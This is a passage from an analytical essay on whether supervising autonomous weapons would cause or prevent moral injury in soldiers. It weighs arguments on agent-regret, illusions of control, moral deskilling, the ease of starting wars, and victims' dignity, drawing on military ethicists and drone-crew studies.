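Alexander argues that supervisors may not feel like bystanders because of what he calls "moral enmeshment", a bond between person and machine close enough for the person to feel responsible for what the machine does. He draws partly on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who thought that people and their tools act together as a "collective". When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour would say the chimp and the stick reach it together. Marines learn a creed in which they promise that they and their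 rifle will become part of each other. A Marine cannot control the bullet after firing, since the wind may shift or someone may step in front of the target, but still feels responsible for where it lands. Alexander thinks the operator of an autonomous weapon could feel the same about its attacks.

There is better evidence that soldiers grow attached to robots. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and genders. Some teams held something like a funeral for a destroyed robot, or asked the workshop to repair a damaged one without replacing its parts so they would get the same robot back. A few soldiers risked their lives to protect one.

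But attachment is not the same as guilt, and these robots had saved their teams from bombs. Someone watching sixty disposable drones on a map has less reason to grow attached to them. Autonomy might also weaken the bond that a drone pilot has with the aircraft. Victoria Groom and colleagues, who study how people respond to robots and whom Alexander cites, write that people can feel that a robot they steer is part of them, whereas they treat an autonomous robot much as they would treat another person. The remaining bond could resemble a commander's tie to a subordinate, which can cause guilt, but perhaps less than having done the killing oneself.

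Alexander calls the argument a theoretical exploration and does not claim that every operator will suffer. The argument gives armed forces a reason to look for such guilt, but no estimate of how common it would be.

### Agent-regret

Alexander's other argument, which does not assume a special bond with the machine, uses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who blamelessly killed a child. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret". Unlike a bystander, who can regret only that the child died, the driver can regret having killed the child, and he may want to make amends even though he owes none. Alexander quotes the philosopher David Sussman, who adds that we expect such a driver to resist being told that he is not to blame.

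Because of moral luck, two equally careful supervisors could feel very differently about the same decision. Suppose both check the same evidence and let identical attacks proceed. One drone destroys a tank, and the other hits a tank with two children hiding behind it. Only the second drone's supervisor is likely to lie awake over the decision.

A supervisor would feel agent-regret more strongly if they saw themselves as the agent. The driver was at the wheel, whereas a passenger on a bus that hits a child would be shaken but wouldn't feel, "I did this." A supervisor who launched the weapon is closer to the driver, or to Alexander's owner of a self-driving car. One who took over after someone else launched it is more like a bus passenger sitting beside an emergency brake, who might be tormented for years by the thought that they could have pulled it in time.

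Soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons could therefore still feel agent-regret, but it is not a disorder. A person may feel it deeply for a month, visit the family's grave and recover. It also arises mainly when something goes wrong. If software made half as many fatal mistakes per attack as people do, supervisors would have fewer occasions to feel it, unless the force also carried out at least twice as many attacks.

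### Responsibility without control

The ethicist Jai Galliott, who co-wrote the 2022 paper proposing autonomous weapons as a way to prevent moral injury, has also described how they could cause it. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Galliott suggests that operators may suffer moral injury if a system limits their ability to oversee a killing and keep it in line with their own values or those of their armed force. On this view, taking the decision away from conscientious soldiers can harm them, because they know what ought to happen and have the job of ensuring it, but can't.

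Molendijk, Peperkamp and van der Maarel explain how this might happen by comparing drone crews with imagined supervisors of armed autonomous drones. Their crew data come from Madeleine Rauch and Shahzad Ansari's 2022 study of US Air Force drone personnel. In the Asser Institute abstract, they write that soldiers with trauma from a deployment often report having felt powerless, and that psychologists tend to think believing one has control over events is protective. They developed the comparison in a 2026 book chapter, which describes three dangers, according to Longo's summary.

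A constant stream of video and data can give supervisors an illusion of control, which breaks when jamming cuts the picture or reports contradict each other. They then feel helpless when they most need to act. For example, a supervisor might watch a valley road clearly for three weeks, then lose the picture as a drone begins its attack. A second later, the supervisor remembers that a bus comes through every morning at that time.

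People can also feel a sense of moral failure, or "tragic remorse", even if they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible, much as in Williams's example. Some may cope by disengaging morally, which could ease their distress but also make them worse supervisors.

The third danger is that supervisors may come to doubt that the machine selects its targets fairly, perhaps after learning that its target profile treats any man standing near a tank as a member of the crew. They may then turn against the organisation that told them to rely on it. This resembles moral injury in Jonathan Shay's sense, a betrayal by those in authority. Better leadership might help, though it would not correct a bad target profile. Colon Rivera and colleagues found that drone personnel with more support from their leaders tended to feel less betrayed.

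Molendijk and colleagues expect delegation to ease the burden of making life-or-death decisions. Other difficulties would persist, such as seeing the target closely on a screen or moving between war and family life every day, and new ones would probably appear. These are careful predictions rather than findings, because no supervisors took part.

### Killing without danger

Christian Enemark, who studies the ethics of drone warfare, argues in *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* that operators who face no physical risk may become victims of their own violence if they conclude that they have betrayed their beliefs about how a good person behaves. Supervision would not remove this difficulty. Soldiers under fire can tell themselves that the enemy was trying to kill them. Longo, citing Enemark's *Moralities of Drone Violence*, describes remote operators as lacking the "moral permission" to kill that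 people usually feel when they are in danger.

Delegation would not remove the problem of killing from safety, because a supervisor in Nevada is as safe as a drone pilot there. The problem might even grow, because neither the supervisor nor the machine's other users would have faced the person they killed. But some remote crews protect troops who are under attack, and can see the danger to those troops as permission to kill. The problem is probably worst when the victim threatened nobody at the time, as when a man is killed asleep at home.

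### The case that supervision would help

None of these arguments shows that supervision is worse for soldiers overall. Its defenders can accept that some supervisors will suffer and still argue that fewer soldiers will suffer in total.

Delegation could reduce the number of soldiers who become ill even if it raised the risk to each one. Suppose that 100 operators approve every attack and five of them develop a lasting disorder. If 25 supervisors could handle the same attacks, and supervision raised the risk to each person from 5% to 12%, three would become ill. The risk would have to reach 20% for the total to return to five. Studies that compare rates per person cannot rule out this kind of benefit.

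Delegation could also plausibly lower the risk per person. Colon Rivera and colleagues found that events for which people felt responsible had some of the strongest links to moral injury. In the Belgian experiment described earlier, cadets felt less responsible when a machine recommended whether to fire. If delegating the whole decision makes soldiers feel even less responsible, it may also reduce moral injury. Scharre, who does not advocate autonomous weapons, also presumes that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if machines did the killing. If these weapons replaced infantry rather than drone crews, they would also spare soldiers the gunfire and explosions that cause much ordinary PTSD.

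This is a reasonable case, and the studies of drone crews do not refute it. But it depends on two conditions that a government may not meet. First, the force has to use autonomy to expose fewer people, not to carry out more attacks. If it kept all 100 operators as supervisors and quadrupled the number of attacks, then at a 12% risk, twelve of them would have a disorder instead of five. Second, the supervisors need enough time and information to do their job. Otherwise, their relief at not having to decide may give way to distress at being unable to intervene.

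Riesen also claims, in an essay for the Blog of the APA, that no other feasible measure would reduce the risk as much. This claim is harder to defend. If long hours cause a good part of the distress, the shorter shifts mentioned earlier might help as much. Nobody has compared the two measures, and shorter shifts would be much easier to test.

### What US Army chaplains were preparing for in 2026

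Armed forces have begun to prepare for moral injury from these weapons, although it is not yet clear whether delegation protects soldiers' mental health. In early September 2026, some chaplains in US Army Europe and Africa attended a small conference on the moral and spiritual effects of missions that rely on artificial intelligence. *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the training covered the dissociation soldiers may feel when they fly drones in combat through video goggles, and the possibility that automated systems will leave troops less time to consider the moral consequences of their actions.

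These are nearly opposite problems. A pilot who sees a person die at arm's length and feels unreal afterwards has had too much contact with the killing, while a soldier whose machine acts before they can think has had too little. Jesse Kirkpatrick, a military ethicist at George Mason University, told Campbell that moral injury could come from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". But Kirkpatrick also described an operator who watches a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children football in the evening, and later takes part in killing him. Kirkpatrick cautioned that it is still unknown whether artificial intelligence makes moral injury more common, and wanted the military to test how different systems affect their users.

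A study that Congress has ordered from the Pentagon will answer only part of this question. It is meant to examine how drone operators and analysts experience long shifts, isolation, exposure to civilian casualties and witnessing remote strikes, according to DefenseScoop (2025). One expert told DefenseScoop that the study would cover an early and very specific kind of drone warfare, and would probably miss the short-range fighting seen in Ukraine. To test the argument for delegation, researchers would also have to follow people who supervise weapons that attack by themselves, and compare them with people who approve similar attacks.

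## Whether killing should weigh on those who order it

Even if soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons feel less guilt than soldiers who approve each attack, as defenders of delegation hope, that would not necessarily be good. In *Army of None*, Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, notes that fewer soldiers with moral injury would mean less suffering, but also thinks that someone should bear the moral burden of war.

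The two remarks are consistent if the burden worth keeping is something other than illness. An army doctor with a drug against flashbacks would have good reason to prescribe it. A drug that made a veteran indifferent to having killed a family by mistake would be much harder to defend, even if the veteran slept better, because the veteran would no longer see how grave the deaths were and might take less care the next time. The first objection is a moral judgment that no experiment could overturn, but the second is a prediction, and there is some evidence about it.

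It also matters who bears the burden. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) begins with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima and hardly any say in the decision. He felt immense guilt about it and became a psychiatric patient. Harry Truman, who ordered the bombing, said that he had never lost any sleep over it.

### Guilt as a restraint on killing

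Renic and Schwarz fear that autonomous weapons will lead to more wrongful killing by making killing more systematic, so that classification, calculation and efficiency come before everything else. Their worry is about this kind of killing, not about systems in general, which all armies and the laws of war rely on. Defenders of autonomous weapons usually have in mind atrocities committed in a rage, such as soldiers murdering villagers. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was done without anger, and that using a machine that feels none does nothing to prevent it.

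Renic and Schwarz take their explanation from Kelman, a psychologist who studied massacres and described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions. In authorisation, an authority approves the violence, so the people who carry it out feel no need to judge it. In routinisation, the organisation divides the killing into small technical tasks, and the moral question rarely comes up. In dehumanisation, the perpetrators stop seeing the victims as people. Like Güneysu, they expect software to take over the authority's role. Monitoring countdowns and error messages gives the supervisor a routine, and the victims appear on the screen as data that the software has already sorted.

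Their closest comparisons are with American wars, and they do not equate these weapons with genocide. In Vietnam, commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, which encouraged troops to count almost anyone in loose black clothing as an enemy. The American drone programme began with the stated aim of killing confirmed top-level terrorists, but the standard slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that he had needed to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice".

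People approved the killing in both cases, so neither shows what happens when they no longer do. The drone programme also gives some reason to doubt that guilt does much to restrain killing. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the dehumanisation occurred mainly among the people who made policy, while many accounts by drone crews describe closeness to the victims and psychological strain. The crews felt the burden, but standards still slipped because the crews did not set them. For guilt to restrain killing, the people who write the target list or set a weapon's limits have to feel it. Delegation gives those people more of the decision, but they see the least of its results.

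Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, objects that the debate has reduced responsibility to legal compliance. The word "responsibility" comes from Latin terms for pledging something in return, which Schwarz takes to imply a relation between people in which those who use force must answer to everyone it affects. The history of a word can't settle what anyone owes. But an officer could satisfy every lawyer that a target profile is legal without thinking about the people it will match, and Scharre's second remark seems to imply that this isn't enough.

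### Fear, anger and fatigue

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks critics compare the machine with a soldier who doesn't exist, one who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. Very few soldiers in a firefight reflect on the meaning of taking a life, since most are trying to stay alive. Heller draws on decades of experiments to show how badly people decide in such conditions:

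| People tested | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian military cadets | Extreme lack of sleep | 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants |
| US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs | Stressful simulated combat | Mental performance fell by more than it does under alcohol |
| Experienced infantry | High anxiety | Shooting accuracy fell by 20% to 40% |
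| Police officers | High anxiety | Wrong decisions about whether to shoot almost doubled, to nearly 20% |
| US military cadets | A glimpse of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress | They more often mistook a tool for a gun |

Another study found that angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit or kick civilians. Training doesn't seem to help much. The US Army has tried to teach soldiers to question their first impressions, but concluded that they often won't have time in combat.

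Most of these results concern people who are exhausted or afraid, so they are weaker evidence about a rested drone operator who is in no danger. But calm people make mistakes too. In 2015 an American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan killed dozens of civilians. According to the account Heller cites, the military had assumed that the building was a Taliban base and took its arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones. Arches are common in the region, so they did not show that the building was a base.

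Heller also offers little evidence about guilt itself. Fear and anger make people more likely to shoot, while the prospect of guilt presumably makes them less likely to. A machine has none of these feelings. A commander who sets its limits in an office a week beforehand has little reason to be afraid but may still feel the weight of the decision. Heller prefers this arrangement, in which people would have time to think as they chose a lawful target and certified in advance that the weapon could attack it properly. The engineer M. L. Cummings calls this "meaningful human certification". Heller also expects that whoever activates the weapon can feel burdened by what it does, perhaps especially because it is so powerful. Scharre's view on this point is similar. It is unclear whether people feel much about victims they never see, and experiments on moral distance have had mixed results.

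Hesitation can save people whom the law would allow a soldier to kill. The just war philosopher Michael Walzer retells an episode from Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War. British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten that he was exposed. They argued about whether to shoot him, and decided to frighten him away. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, since his friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

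In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) argues that the freedom not to fire is valuable and that out-of-the-loop weapons remove it. Even when soldiers may kill, it can be better if they don't, and nobody can change their mind once such a weapon has picked its target. Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh this loss, but wants defenders of the weapons to prove that the weapons would save that many. Heller gives this freedom less weight, because a spared soldier might kill somebody the next day, and an army that often spared its enemies would lose. Pity also can't prevent killings by mistake. By one estimate that Heller cites, misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

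Someone who dreads killing the wrong person may hesitate and look at the picture again, which can correct a misidentification. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon can still do this, or show mercy, but both are harder because the supervisor has to act before the countdown to the attack ends and may then have to explain to a superior why they stopped a lawful strike.

### Losing the skill of deciding

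Relieving soldiers of these decisions may also erode their moral judgment over time, which is the moral deskilling mentioned earlier. In the 1970s the Marxist writer Harry Braverman used "deskilling" for what happened to craftsmen when factories broke their work into simple tasks for machines. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has applied the idea to soldiers' moral judgment, drawing on Aristotle's view that virtue comes from practice. She warns that the whole military profession could lose that judgment unless armed forces take precautions.

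Güneysu, who shares this worry, discusses two cases. One is the American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. Several people usually watched the video, some from other places so that one person's misreading would not sway everyone, but the strikes still hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings. The other case is the war in Gaza, where Israeli officers approved targets that software had suggested and some soldiers openly mocked the dead. Güneysu sees early signs of moral deskilling in this conduct.

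Neither case involved an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because people approved the strikes. Güneysu also names other likely causes in Gaza, including harsh rules of engagement, the army's culture and the great imbalance of power. He says more research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI. The signature strikes could even count against the argument, because the crews had plenty of practice in deciding and it did not make them reliable.

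The theologian Nigel Biggar expects soldiers to become "differently skilled", and Guha and Galliott regard Vallor's prediction of deskilling as speculative. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, and that the military is unlikely to be an exception. That makes the prediction plausible, but a soldier's willingness to ask whether an attack is right may fade differently from a nurse's technical skill.

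It is also uncomfortable to claim that soldiers need to keep making decisions to stay good at making them, because they practise partly on real people. If a machine made fewer mistakes, an army could hardly justify the extra deaths from human decisions as training. It could instead give supervisors simulated cases, including some in which the software is wrong, and commanders could practise in the rehearsals that Devitt proposes for writing control directives. It is uncertain whether people learn moral restraint when they know that nobody will die, but an army could at least find out whether trained supervisors stop more mistaken attacks than untrained ones.

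### Whether wars become easier to start

Soldiers' suffering is one reason governments and voters are reluctant to go to war. If autonomous weapons reduce that suffering, some wars may start that otherwise would not. Amoroso and Tamburrini argued in 2017 that such weapons would make military operations without democratic control more likely, along with breaches of the ban on using force. Riesen quotes this in the essay for the Blog of the APA and replies that the same objection applies to any technology that makes fighting safer. Riesen considers the objection unsupported unless critics can show that autonomous weapons will differ from earlier ones in this respect.

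That reply shows that the problem is old, but it may still be a problem, and bombers and drones may have made some wars easier to start. Heller thinks the claim about autonomous weapons is almost certainly true, at least for democracies, and that critics understate it. Voters also dislike killing foreign civilians. In experiments with two Western publics, support for military action fell as the number of civilian deaths rose, whether or not the victims shared the respondents' religion. If autonomous weapons turn out to be more accurate than soldiers, they will weaken this restraint as well.

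Heller nevertheless argues that the objection does not justify a ban. The same reasoning would require states to give up most weapons of the past century, including high-altitude bombers and sniper rifles. A ban would also bind countries that are defending themselves, such as Ukraine. And it would keep soldiers in danger so that their deaths might deter politicians, which treats the soldiers rather like hostages. Heller calls the situation a tragedy because it is right to make war both more humane and rarer, but success at the first may hinder the second. If a weapon halved the deaths in each war but more than doubled the number of wars, more people would die.

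Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can know the size of the effect. Nobody can say, for example, whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought each other without nuclear weapons. More wars might also mean more just wars, such as interventions to stop a massacre. Leveringhaus is more concerned about small secret attacks. A weapon that needs no radio contact would be well suited to them.

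A move from approval to supervision might also matter most for small attacks. It might affect how readily a government orders one more strike, but it would hardly affect a decision to invade a country, because a drone crew in Nevada is safe either way and few voters know how its members are coping. Obama said the drone programme, which still needed a crew for each aircraft, gave "the illusion that it is not war". If a few supervisors could handle many attacks and felt little about them, the government would have fewer distressed crews to replace and fewer complaints to answer.

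### What the victim is owed

Some critics object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons would save lives, because they think a person about to be killed has a claim to have a human make that decision. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, held that a human should decide each time whether to use force. A person facing a machine, in his words, has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

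An obvious difficulty is that a missile does the same harm whether a person or a machine chose the target. Renic and Schwarz accept this and locate the wrong in how the target is chosen. They think people should be safe from systems that cannot assess everything that bears on whether someone is liable to attack. A system that relies on a camera and a target profile detects only a few of a person's features and selects targets on those alone.

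Leveringhaus answers that killing in war is often impersonal. When an artillery crew fires a mortar shell towards the enemy's positions, nobody decides which soldier will die. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots released bombs on set coordinates from 15,000 feet and never saw whom they hit. Heller adds the example of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it. If these weapons don't violate their victims' dignity, it is hard to see why an autonomous drone must. Heller also points out that the victim of a distant strike can't tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. Some people might even prefer to be killed by a machine, because they would find it especially painful to be killed by someone who could take pity on them but won't.

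This comparison is persuasive for a tank in open country, though Leveringhaus admits that it can also be a reason to think mortars and bombers threaten human dignity too. It is less persuasive in a city. Unlike a mortar shell, a weapon that searches a street for fighters has to distinguish one man from another, and it may pick a man because of what he is carrying or how he walks. A person could have made that judgment about him knowing more of the facts. Renic and Schwarz consider their objection especially strong for counterterrorism and urban warfare.

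If the victim has a claim, it is to attention before the attack. A supervisor who studies the picture for thirty seconds before letting the drone attack has arguably met that claim, at least in part. A supervisor who looks away has not met it at all, even if tormented for years afterwards. The argument from dignity therefore supports giving soldiers time to look, which a lone supervisor of sixty drones does not have, rather than making them feel guilty.

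### What soldiers say

Surveys of military personnel have mostly focused on trust. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who surveyed senior officers at American war colleges, found that officers who supported AI-enabled weapons did not always trust them, and that officers trusted the weapons more when humans oversaw them. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly a thousand future officers of the Australian armed forces and found that many were reluctant to serve beside a weapon that could kill without human control. These findings don't show that soldiers want to keep the burden of killing, since a cadet may distrust such a weapon simply for fear of being shot by it.

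Some people argue that autonomous weapons will lower morale. Operators who work alone in a bunker miss the comradeship that helps other soldiers cope, and may feel that the army sees them as technicians. Enemy soldiers may feel hunted by something they can't see or stop. Berntsen, Kischel and Husmann conclude in *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* that the weapons could either raise or lower morale. The first tanks, though unreliable, encouraged Canadian infantry in 1916, while British sailors in the same war suffered under the constant threat of submarines. The authors rely on historical parallels and have no survey data.

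They recommend that commanders and politicians shape the stories soldiers hear about the new weapons and keep people accountable for how the weapons are used. These two aims could conflict. The most comforting story to tell a supervisor is that the machine does the killing, and a supervisor who believes it may watch less carefully. Berntsen and colleagues see a related danger in soldiers who think their weapons make them invincible, because morale could collapse when the weapons fail.

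In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the former Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) recounts making a wrong decision. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon through the mountains of Khost in eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told the commander about the decision and took responsibility for it.

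Ramos would welcome software that combined the reports and flagged contradictions, and thinks it might have prevented this. But Ramos opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or burying a bomb, and Ramos thinks telling these apart takes judgment, which more data and computing power cannot supply. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less to misidentify.

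The story's evidence about accuracy fits Heller's argument at least as well. An experienced leader with elite troops, air support and several sources that agreed still got it wrong after twenty hours of fighting, and a machine, which doesn't tire, might not have. The story better supports Scharre's second remark. The wounded men's commander knew within moments who had made the decision, because Ramos said so. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon could say the same after it hits the wrong people, but only if the army had made clear beforehand that the officer would answer for the weapon's mistakes.
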